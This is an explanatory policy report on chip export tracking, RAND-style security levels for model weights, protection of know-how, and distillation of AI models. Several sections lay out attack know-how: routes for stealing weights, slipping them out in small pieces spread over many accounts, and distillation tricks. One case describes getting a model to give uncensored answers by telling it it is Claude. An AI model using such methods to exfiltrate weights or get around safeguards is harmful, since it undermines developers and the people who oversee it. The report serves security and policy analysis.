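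A smuggler can also disconnect the chip or block the exchange, which is easier. A chip that doesn't reply hasn't necessarily been diverted, since it may be broken, switched off or on a network with no outside connection. But inspectors can focus on the chips that don't reply. If 98,000 of a site's 100,000 chips reply from the right place, an auditor can sample the other 2,000 instead of the whole site. If half of those are missing, checking five at random gives a 97% chance of finding that at least one is missing.

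Timing cannot show who is using a chip or for what. A Chinese company could rent chips in Johor under a false identity, and the chips would still pass the location test.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. A House committee approved a version in March 2026. The Act is now part of the pending defence bill, whose final text may differ.

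Huizenga (2026) offered the most detailed recent proposal, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, in June for the House defence bill. It would let the Commerce Department choose among on-site audits, attestations, timed signals and other methods that show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted a chip. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies, for instance by accepting declarations from American cloud firms but demanding timed signals from resellers in places with a history of smuggling.

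Attestations would have to come from a company headquartered in the United States, one of its subsidiaries or another entity that the department considers reliable. The American companies would have to keep secure control of the chips throughout their operation, repair and disposal.

| Time after enactment | What the Commerce Department must do | Date if the bill became law in mid-December 2026 |
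|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the methods it plans to use | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publish draft rules | September 2027 |
| 1 year | Issue final rules and start requiring verification | December 2027 |
| 2 years | Report on stronger methods, then again each year for three years | December 2028 |

The department could keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require companies to report chips whose location they cannot confirm. It could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met, but would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

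The amendment would not require companies to change their hardware or install a "kill switch", a feature that disables a chip remotely. It also would not cover chips inside the United States. Chips already abroad would need verification only if someone exported them again or transferred them within a country.

That last gap would shrink quickly. When quarterly sales of computing capacity double every nine months, the total ever sold also roughly doubles in that time. If exports grew at the same rate, about half of all exported capacity would be covered by the rule nine months after it began, and 84% after two years.

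### Nvidia's software and the objections

Nvidia announced a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Customers install a program that reports on the health and inventory of their chips. It can also estimate the chips' location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia built it first for its Blackwell chips, which have better security features, while looking for ways to support older ones. Using it was voluntary at first, so a smuggler could decline to install it.

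On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's testimony, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the service, so that the Commerce Department could audit their chips. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The service covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about half a percent of all AI chips shipped by the end of 2025.

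The requirement is well suited to a company like Megaspeed. It may be less effective against a front company that buys from a server maker and sends the machines abroad unopened, because that company won't switch them on or install the software. Nvidia would have to get server makers to report every buyer, then investigate the chips that never appear in the system.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replied that working prototypes already ran on Nvidia's H100 chips. It also objected to trade associations' demand for proof that tracking works at global scale before any rule takes effect, because nobody can provide that proof without deploying the technology.

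Nvidia privately took a different view from its trade association, according to Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips and sponsors the bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, quotes him as saying that Nvidia's representatives reacted to the measures with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way.

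Nvidia's new requirement makes it hard to argue that tracking chips is infeasible when customers cooperate. It doesn't show how well the method would resist a smuggler who has months alone with the hardware. Finding that out would require a public test in which skilled attackers try to extract a key or fake a reply.

Cost no longer looks like a major obstacle either. According to Infobae, a September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, found that timed signals were the cheapest of the bill's options.

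Another objection is that tracking creates new vulnerabilities. Any program that can read data from every chip in a data centre is a target for hackers, and so is a central list of where the world's AI chips are. In July 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the company's chips had location tracking and remote shutdown features (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors (hidden means of access).

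The risk of exposing customers' information depends heavily on the design. A timed signal needs only the chip's identity, a signature and the time of the reply, so it can leave out the customer's data, code and workload. Software that also reports how hard each chip is working reveals more and deserves closer scrutiny. Publishing the code and letting outsiders test it would help foreign customers check what the software collects.

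CSIS warns that badly designed tracking requirements could erode the trust that American dominance of the chip market depends on. Customers abroad may not want a US company and the US government to know where their computers are, and some might turn to Huawei. Supporters answer that tracking could make American chips easier to buy. According to the bill as introduced in the US Congress, better detection could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries.

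This benefit will matter to customers only if Washington delivers it. A Malaysian company that needs a licence for each shipment may accept a location check in return for faster approval, but it has little reason to want one added to the existing paperwork. Huizenga's amendment calls for recommendations from the department on loosening the controls for chips with security mechanisms, but does not oblige it to act on them.

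In the November scandal at Nvidia, Huang resigned for 11 days after reports of his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The scandal gave the bill more momentum, and Foster told MIT Technology Review that it had increased his colleagues' support for tracking.

### Controls that limit use

Location checks can reveal that a chip has gone missing, but they don't stop the new owner from using it. Some proposals call for chips with built-in limits on use. In 2025 Foster planned a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence, according to Reuters. He now plans to propose in 2027 that advanced chips verify a licence to operate before they can connect.

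One possible design uses licences that expire. The manufacturer or a government agency issues a digital licence that names the chip and an end date. Each time the chip starts, its built-in software checks the signature and date, and blocks or slows the chip if the licence is missing or has expired. To renew the licence, the owner would have to pass an audit or a timed location test. A similar system could allow a chip to work alone but not with thousands of others, which would permit small jobs but prevent large training runs.

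A stolen chip with a 90-day licence could run for up to three months. A one-day licence would stop it almost at once, but a failure of the licensing system could then shut down honest customers' data centres within a day. A hacker or hostile government that gained control of the system could shut them down deliberately. Foreign buyers would also depend on the US government's goodwill at every renewal, so the objection about trust applies much more strongly to licensing than to location checks alone.

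Parts of the technology already exist. Nvidia's recent chips can prove their identity, and Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. Those systems are mainly used by customers who want to keep a good relationship with the seller. But a smuggler with a laboratory could attack the chip physically or try to install altered software.

A lock can discourage smuggling even if it can be broken. Epoch AI puts the black-market price of diverted servers at up to 1.5 to 2 times the original price. For an H100 at its release price of $34,000, that leaves smugglers a margin of $17,000 to $34,000. Smuggling for resale stops being profitable if breaking the lock costs more than that per chip, although a government might still pay. If an attacker finds a software flaw that works on every chip, the cost per chip falls to almost nothing.

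Usage controls are much further from deployment than location checks. Huizenga's amendment would have the Commerce Department study ways to prevent unauthorised use and report within two years of enactment. The department could then take up to two more years to require stronger mechanisms. If the bill became law in December 2026, that deadline would fall around the end of 2030. The amendment would not direct the department to require a kill switch, so Foster's licensing system would need a separate law.

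## Protecting closed model weights from theft

Controls on chips make it harder for a rival to train a model, but a thief who copies the weights of a finished model can skip the training. In the earlier example, 100,000 H100s took about 17 days to train a model of one trillion weights. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, that run costs about $80 million, not counting salaries, data or failed experiments, and produces a single one-terabyte file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

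### What a thief gains and still needs

To run a stolen model, a thief needs computing power, engineers and knowledge of the model's architecture, which is how its layers are arranged and connected. RAND thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights file. The thief also needs software that spreads the model over several chips and turns text into tokens and back, but a competent team could adapt one of the free programs that already do this for open models.

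The 13 H100s that can hold the trillion-weight model would be enough for a criminal group with a narrow purpose. A state that wanted to offer a stolen model to millions of people would need far more chips, so export controls also limit what a rival can do with stolen weights.

A thief who steals a model's weights gets only that version, while the developer keeps the staff, data and methods for building the next one. But the developer cannot see how people use the stolen copy or cut off those who misuse it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that many safeguards are part of the weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version.

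RAND counts one definite case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. In 2023 someone posted Meta's Llama weights online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Neither leak required hacking, because both came from outsiders the developer had trusted with a copy.

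### RAND's framework

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to work out how much protection a model needs against different attackers. A developer first decides which attackers it wants to keep out. RAND sorts them into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and each grade can do everything the grades below it can. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an operation at the top grade to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. AI agents are now possible attackers too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities.

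The developer then reviews the ways in. RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- stealing passwords and other credentials
- breaking the access-control system
- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, including copying a model through its answers
- reaching isolated networks or intercepting signals
- entering buildings or tampering with equipment
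- attacking suppliers
- bribing, pressuring or planting people

RAND's experts scored the feasibility of each attack vector from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three lower grades but higher for state attackers, so a company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against these vectors.

The scores describe a single operation, but an attacker who tries repeatedly is more likely to succeed at least once. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

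Finally, the developer chooses a security level and applies its measures along with those of every lower level. RAND does not say which models need which level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of its measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random (OC1) | Multifactor login; regular software updates; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort (OC2) | Weights only on servers; managed encryption keys; outside security reviews |
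| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders (OC3) | Access only through restricted software; approval by several people; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups (OC4) | Encryption during use; hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers of security |

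A strong defence against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. A developer with excellent encryption can still have its weights stolen if someone leaves an unprotected copy on another server.

RAND's security levels (SLs) rest on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A developer that has applied every SL4 measure therefore cannot be sure of keeping out the attackers that SL4 is meant to stop. Simulated attacks by skilled teams would be better evidence of its security.

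### Few copies and two-person approval

A developer cannot guard weights that it has lost track of. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops. At SL2, RAND recommends moving all copies to a few monitored servers. At SL3, even authorised staff can reach the weights only through a program that makes the weights hard to copy. For instance, the program might let a researcher run or fine-tune the model but have no command for exporting the file.

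A popular service needs many copies of the model in memory. If every 13 chips hold the whole trillion-weight model, a service running on 100,000 chips has about 7,700 copies. With that many copies, the developer should aim to minimize the number of places where a person or program can read the weights.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, and others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. Restricted software makes this less of a problem, because it lets researchers work with the model without being able to take the weights.

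Two-person approval means nobody can copy the weights, or change who has access to them, without a colleague's consent. A developer can enforce this by splitting a decryption key between two people so that neither part works alone. A thief then has to bribe two employees or take over two accounts. The method fails if the two people collude, or if the second approves every request without checking it.

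### Encryption during use

A stored file is easy to encrypt because nobody needs to read it while it sits on a disk. Running the model is harder, because the chip has to multiply the actual numbers. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted until they reach a protected part of the chip:

1. The chip sends a key server a signed report of its identity and the software it has loaded.
2. The key server checks the report against a list of approved chips and programs, and releases the decryption key only if everything matches.
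3. The chip decrypts the weights in protected memory, which the host computer and its administrators cannot read.
4. The chip encrypts its results before sending them out.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step, although it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still find gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection depends partly on the server's main processor, so the AI chip does not fully control its own memory. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from their security claims, so the claims do not cover a thief who can open the machine.

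Approved programs can also leak weights if an attacker controls the host computer and combines permitted operations in a harmful order. The chip could refuse any unapproved sequence, or run only a few large programs that engineers have checked for leaks. Thiergart and colleagues are not yet sure that either method will work for training and research.

### Isolated networks

An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no connection to the internet, so a remote hacker cannot reach it directly. Attackers can still get malicious code in on a USB stick or in new equipment. Stuxnet, a computer worm, infected Iran's uranium enrichment plant even though the plant's network was air-gapped.

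Isolation also conflicts with selling access to a model, because customers must connect to it. RAND's SL5 measures make an exception for models serving users. Thiergart pointed out in 2025 that it is an open question whether a developer could serve the public at all while meeting SL5.

### Limits on outgoing data

An attacker who gets past these defences still has to move the weights out. A developer can slow this down by sending all outgoing traffic through hardware with a fixed maximum speed, which the attacker cannot raise from inside the network.

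time in seconds = file size in bits ÷ outgoing bits per second

Transferring out one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

| Outgoing limit | One terabyte (a trillion weights at 8 bits) | Four gigabytes (eight billion weights at 4 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 32 seconds |
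| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 53 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 hours |

The right limit on outbound data depends on how quickly the developer expects to notice a theft. If that might take 30 days, the limit for a terabyte of weights should be below about 3 megabits per second, or half that if a thief could first compress the weights from 8 bits per parameter to 4.

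A slow theft also gives the thief an older model. The best open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months, so a thief who spends 93 days copying a model may finish shortly before anyone can download one about as good. A model the developer keeps for its own use may be further ahead of open models and hold its value longer.

A research cluster can work under a tight limit on outgoing data. At 1 megabit per second, it can still send about 11 gigabytes a day, which is plenty for test scores, graphs and written results. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the traffic further by processing results next to the weights and removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

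A public service needs much more bandwidth than a limit of 1 megabit per second allows. At four bytes per token, an answer that arrives at 50 tokens per second uses 1,600 bits per second, so the limit would allow only about 600 answers at a time. A million simultaneous answers need 1.6 gigabits per second, which is enough to send out a terabyte of weights in under an hour and a half.

The service could instead limit the output each account receives. One account receiving 1,600 bits per second would need about 160 years to collect a terabyte, but 10,000 accounts could do it in six days. The thief would first have to plant code that sends pieces of the weights in place of answers, and a filter might detect that the output does not look like ordinary text.

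RAND reports a heated debate about these limits. Some experts thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The first view is reasonable for a research cluster and the second for a public service. The limits depend on the weights being much larger than the data that has to leave, so they give little protection to a small specialised model. They give none against someone who physically removes a drive.

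### The SL5 standard and its costs

In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. The first draft of its standard (Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026) covers measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features. The aim is to let a developer put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding it needs to.

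The standard places a developer's most sensitive research on an isolated network. Within that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", smaller isolated areas that run only approved software and have hardware limits on outgoing data. AI agents can run experiments elsewhere on the network without direct access to the weights.

Researchers could not write and try out code interactively inside an enclave, because engineers would have to test and digitally sign every program first. Phones, cameras and video calls would be banned from the secure rooms, which would normally have no windows. Two people with the highest internal clearance would have to be present at all times and escort anyone with a lower clearance. New training data would be held in a separate area for screening.

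The standard also makes it hard to train one model at several sites. Each enclave must be in a single building, and data above the outgoing limit must travel on encrypted drives. Google's training run across four US regions used links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, thousands of times faster than a limit of 1 megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might physically deliver updates to each other once a day, but call the idea speculative.

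Nobody can say how much working this way would slow a developer's research until one tries it. RAND found that the most controversial measures were those that would greatly reduce productivity and collaboration. Thiergart warned in 2025 that separating information as strictly as US government programmes often do would be prohibitively expensive for AI companies, and that government clearances take too long. Many of the companies' technical staff are also not US citizens.

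The buildings would be expensive too. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of the RAND framework, proposes small pilot sites that run models but do not train them, followed by government-owned data centres that would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo argues that the government should prepare these facilities before deciding whether to require them. This would avoid slowing current research, but the money would be wasted if nobody ever needed SL5.

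Waiting is also risky. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5. The institute's chief executive co-leads the task force, so the institute has an interest in making the work seem urgent.

### Where developers stand

Outside estimates put the leading developers around the middle of RAND's scale. In May 2025 Thiergart thought most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts them at roughly SL3. At that level they could probably stop a criminal gang but not a capable state. Both are personal judgements rather than the results of inspections.

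METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists weight security as a common element. According to Nevo, the developers' security commitments in early 2025 were often weak. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, though it has since revised its policy. OpenAI named no specific security measures or benchmarks for models that could make biological or chemical terrorism more likely.

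Anthropic has published more about its security. In May 2025 it introduced protections against non-state attackers, including two-person approval, limits on outgoing data and controls on the software staff can use. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that by February 2026 Anthropic's systems also ran only approved programs, an SL4 measure. But Anthropic enforced its limits on outgoing data through the network, whereas SL4 requires hardware enforcement.

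Anthropic's policy from the same month separates the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. Zvi notes in his commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy recommends SL4 for the industry, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive. This recommendation is weaker than a promise by Anthropic to reach SL4 by a certain date.

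Outsiders cannot fully check these statements or how well the protections work, because Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* leaves out some details. The omission is reasonable, since those details could help attackers. Full-time employees, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company can read the complete version.

A limit that stretches the theft of model weights over weeks helps only if someone notices in time, and a known incident gives some independent evidence that detection can be slow. In 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to use Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the flaw gave access to Anthropic's models for several weeks. Anthropic stopped the misuse within 90 minutes of learning about it,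 but it learned from an outside tip. The contractors used the model but did not get its weights.

### Protecting know-how

Limits on outgoing data do almost nothing to prevent the theft of know-how. A ten-kilobyte note describing a new training method can leave through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in less than a tenth of a second.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's framework to know-how in July 2026. They list 44 attack vectors and define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same grades of attacker as RAND. The experts they consulted judged it highly feasible for even amateurs to exploit human weaknesses. An employee might accidentally reveal something useful in a conference talk or casual conversation.

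Their main defence is compartmentalisation, which limits each person's access to the information they need for their work. ISL1 and ISL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal labels for sensitive information, separated networks and a programme for detecting insider threats. The top two levels may require shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures would probably need government help.

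Restrictions on sharing know-how could slow research more than protecting weights does, because researchers solve problems by sharing ideas. These restrictions are more useful for a method that rivals would take years to discover than for one they are about to find. A company can therefore choose a high level of security for its weights and a lower level for its know-how. It still needs adequate weight security to protect its methods, since stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to build the model.

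Information about AI technology has leaked several times. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and that Anthropic accidentally published source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, in March 2026.

The best-known prosecution of an insider involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged him with stealing more than 500 confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres while he secretly worked with two Chinese technology companies. According to the indictment, he spent about a year pasting information from Google's files into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office, which made it look as if Ding was at work. A federal jury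 convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

Ding took documents rather than model weights, so requiring two people to approve any copying of weights would not have stopped him. Monitoring uploads more closely or checking his badge records against his travel might have.

### Legal duties

Nevo gives two reasons why companies spend too little on security. A theft could harm many people besides the company, and a developer that invests heavily in security may fall behind competitors that do not. RAND has also studied security rules in other industries, such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that created those rules believed the market alone would not produce enough protection.

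The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that sign it must say which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. This security goal roughly matches SL3. They also agree to keep a register of the devices that hold weights, encrypt the weights and restrict access to them. They must report a serious security breach, including theft of weights, within five days.

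The Code's security duties do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. They also end when a developer publishes the model's weights, since the developer would then achieve nothing by guarding its own copies. METR (2025) offers a free template, including a security section, for the safety framework that the Code requires.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights. The law does not set a minimum security level. It also does not require developers to report every theft of weights, because a theft counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. Anthropic (2026) has proposed counting any unauthorised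 removal of a covered model's weights, which would give the authorities a chance to respond before anyone is hurt.

The United States also came close to controlling the export of closed weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, best known for its limits on chips, would have required licences to export the weights of many closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The government never enforced the rule and has since rescinded it. The rule could have reduced theft indirectly by discouraging developers from keeping copies of weights in poorly protected foreign data centres.

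## Preventing a model from being copied through its answers

A company that cannot steal a rival's weights may still be able to copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student's developer can buy those outputs without having access to the teacher's weights, so encrypting the weights or keeping them on isolated networks does not prevent distillation.

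### How distillation works

The developer usually starts with a student that already handles language well, such as an open model. It then takes four steps:

1. It collects questions that exercise the skill it wants, such as programming tasks.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, if possible with the reasoning behind them.
3. It discards bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.
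4. It trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers, token by token.

The fourth step works like ordinary training, with the teacher's answers as the text. The training program shifts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −(1 ÷ T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to each token. The loss falls as the student assigns the teacher's answer a higher probability.

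A teacher can also score several answers from the student, and further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic says that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used its Claude models this way.

### What a student learns

A model can learn another model's reasoning habits from surprisingly few examples. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions chosen from a pool of 59,000, with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. Its score on a 30-problem mathematics competition rose from 26.7% to 50%. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3%, or one more problem solved, while training on 1,000 examples picked at random gave 36.7%. The model probably knew most of the mathematics already and learned to work through problems at greater length.

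DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model in January 2025, using about 800,000 examples. A student model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the AIME 2024 math competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same starting model reached only 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, without a teacher.

Broad knowledge is harder to copy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the small models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had mainly learned its confident style. On a test of factual questions, the score of a model with 13 billion weights fell from 20% to 15% after this general training. Training on 6,000 ChatGPT examples made for that test raised the score to 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%.

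A student model may also fail to learn skills that the teacher's developer blocks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 software flaws. K3 averaged 32.2% and never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% and did so on 20 flaws. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, but customers get versions that refuse much of this work, so Moonshot may have had few such answers to copy. Even so, blocking answers may not delay competitors for long. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), by September an American developer judged the newest model from Z.AI (also called Zhipu) comparable to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview at building attacks.

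### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI told a House committee on 12 February that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and had hidden where their requests came from. The News reports that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Eleven days later Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It says it identified the companies through internet addresses, infrastructure details and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that, in some cases, industry partners had seen the same activity on their own platforms. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

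In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting a further 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The Standard reported that Alibaba did not immediately reply to a request for comment.

Google's position is less clear. Mahmood, a think-tank researcher, told Congress in April that Google was among the companies that had accused Chinese firms. Google's February threat report describes more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its reasoning, but attributes such attempts to companies and researchers "all over the world".

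Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also complained of distillation campaigns in an April memo. In July he said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Moonshot had not responded, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*.

In September, three US security agencies published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and call distillation the core of the companies' strategy. Beijing had already called such claims baseless, and it threatened countermeasures, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

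The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period, and DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have treated separate campaigns as one. They also list OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI published that model under a licence that lets anyone train on its outputs.

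### Independent evidence

The accusers have published only summaries of the account records they hold. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers criticised the lack of evidence.

Outsiders can test the finished models instead. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. When two other researchers, Benji Berczi and Kyuhee Kim, told Z.AI's GLM 5.2 that it was Claude, it gave uncensored answers to 85% of politically sensitive questions about China, up from 17%. Telling K3 the same thing hardly changed its behaviour. An article reposted on SoylentNews quotes the pair as saying that the result "is not proof of a distillation".

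A model can learn to call itself Claude from conversations that users post online, so these findings show that a model was exposed to Claude's text but not how its developer got that text. The findings are consistent with the accusations but don't confirm the numbers, which an independent auditor with access to the companies' records could check.

### How much text the campaigns could have yielded

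The alleged volumes are large compared with those in published experiments. The table assumes an average answer of 1,000 tokens. An average of 300 tokens would reduce the totals to about a third, and an average of 3,000 would triple them.

| Accused company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Tokens in the answers | Exchanges compared with DeepSeek's 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 150 million | 0.2 times |
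| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 4 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13 billion | 16 times |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 28.8 billion | 36 times |

Even the smallest campaign had 150 times as many exchanges as the s1 experiment had examples (1,000), but an exchange is not always a complete example. If a programming task takes 50 exchanges, Alibaba's total comes to 576,000 tasks, fewer than DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. Anthropic also says that resellers mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests, so some of the traffic may have been unrelated to training.

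The answers could not replace a model's first stage of training, because Alibaba's 28.8 billion tokens are only 0.3% of the ten trillion in the earlier example of a trillion-weight model. But they are more than enough to refine an existing model.

The answers would also be cheap. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, they would cost $720,000, although long programming sessions would add charges for the text sent in. Training a trillion-weight model on them once would take 6 × 10¹² × 2.88 × 10¹⁰, or about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The 758 H100s that trigger the new US rental rule could do that in about a week. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips and so strengthens the case for export controls. This argument is more convincing for the trial-and-error training that often follows than for training on saved answers.

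### Defences and their costs

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so buyers go through resellers, which US agencies call "transfer stations". One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic has tightened its checks in the programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, which the resellers had exploited most. Stricter identity checks inconvenience honest customers and make the provider collect more personal data.

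Per-account limits do little against such a network. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges, spread over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, come to about 26 per account per day, and a busy programmer could send more than that. Providers therefore have to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, near-identical prompts or activity that never pauses at night.

A legitimate company running automated tests can also show these patterns. Suppose 25,000 of a provider's 25 million accounts are fraudulent, and a detector catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. It will flag about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and 250,000 honest ones. Combining several signals would reduce the errors, but the provider would still need to know the detector's error rate before acting on its flags.

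This matters most for the agencies' advice to alter answers secretly. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists several methods, including limiting how deeply a model reasons and sending suspects to a weaker model without telling them. A distiller who doesn't notice will train on worse data. An honest customer mistaken for a distiller will too or, more seriously, may rely on a poor answer in its work.

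Providers can also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning or show only a summary. This removes some of the most valuable training material, but it also makes it harder for customers to see where an answer went wrong. Distillers can partly get around the restriction by asking the model to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude.

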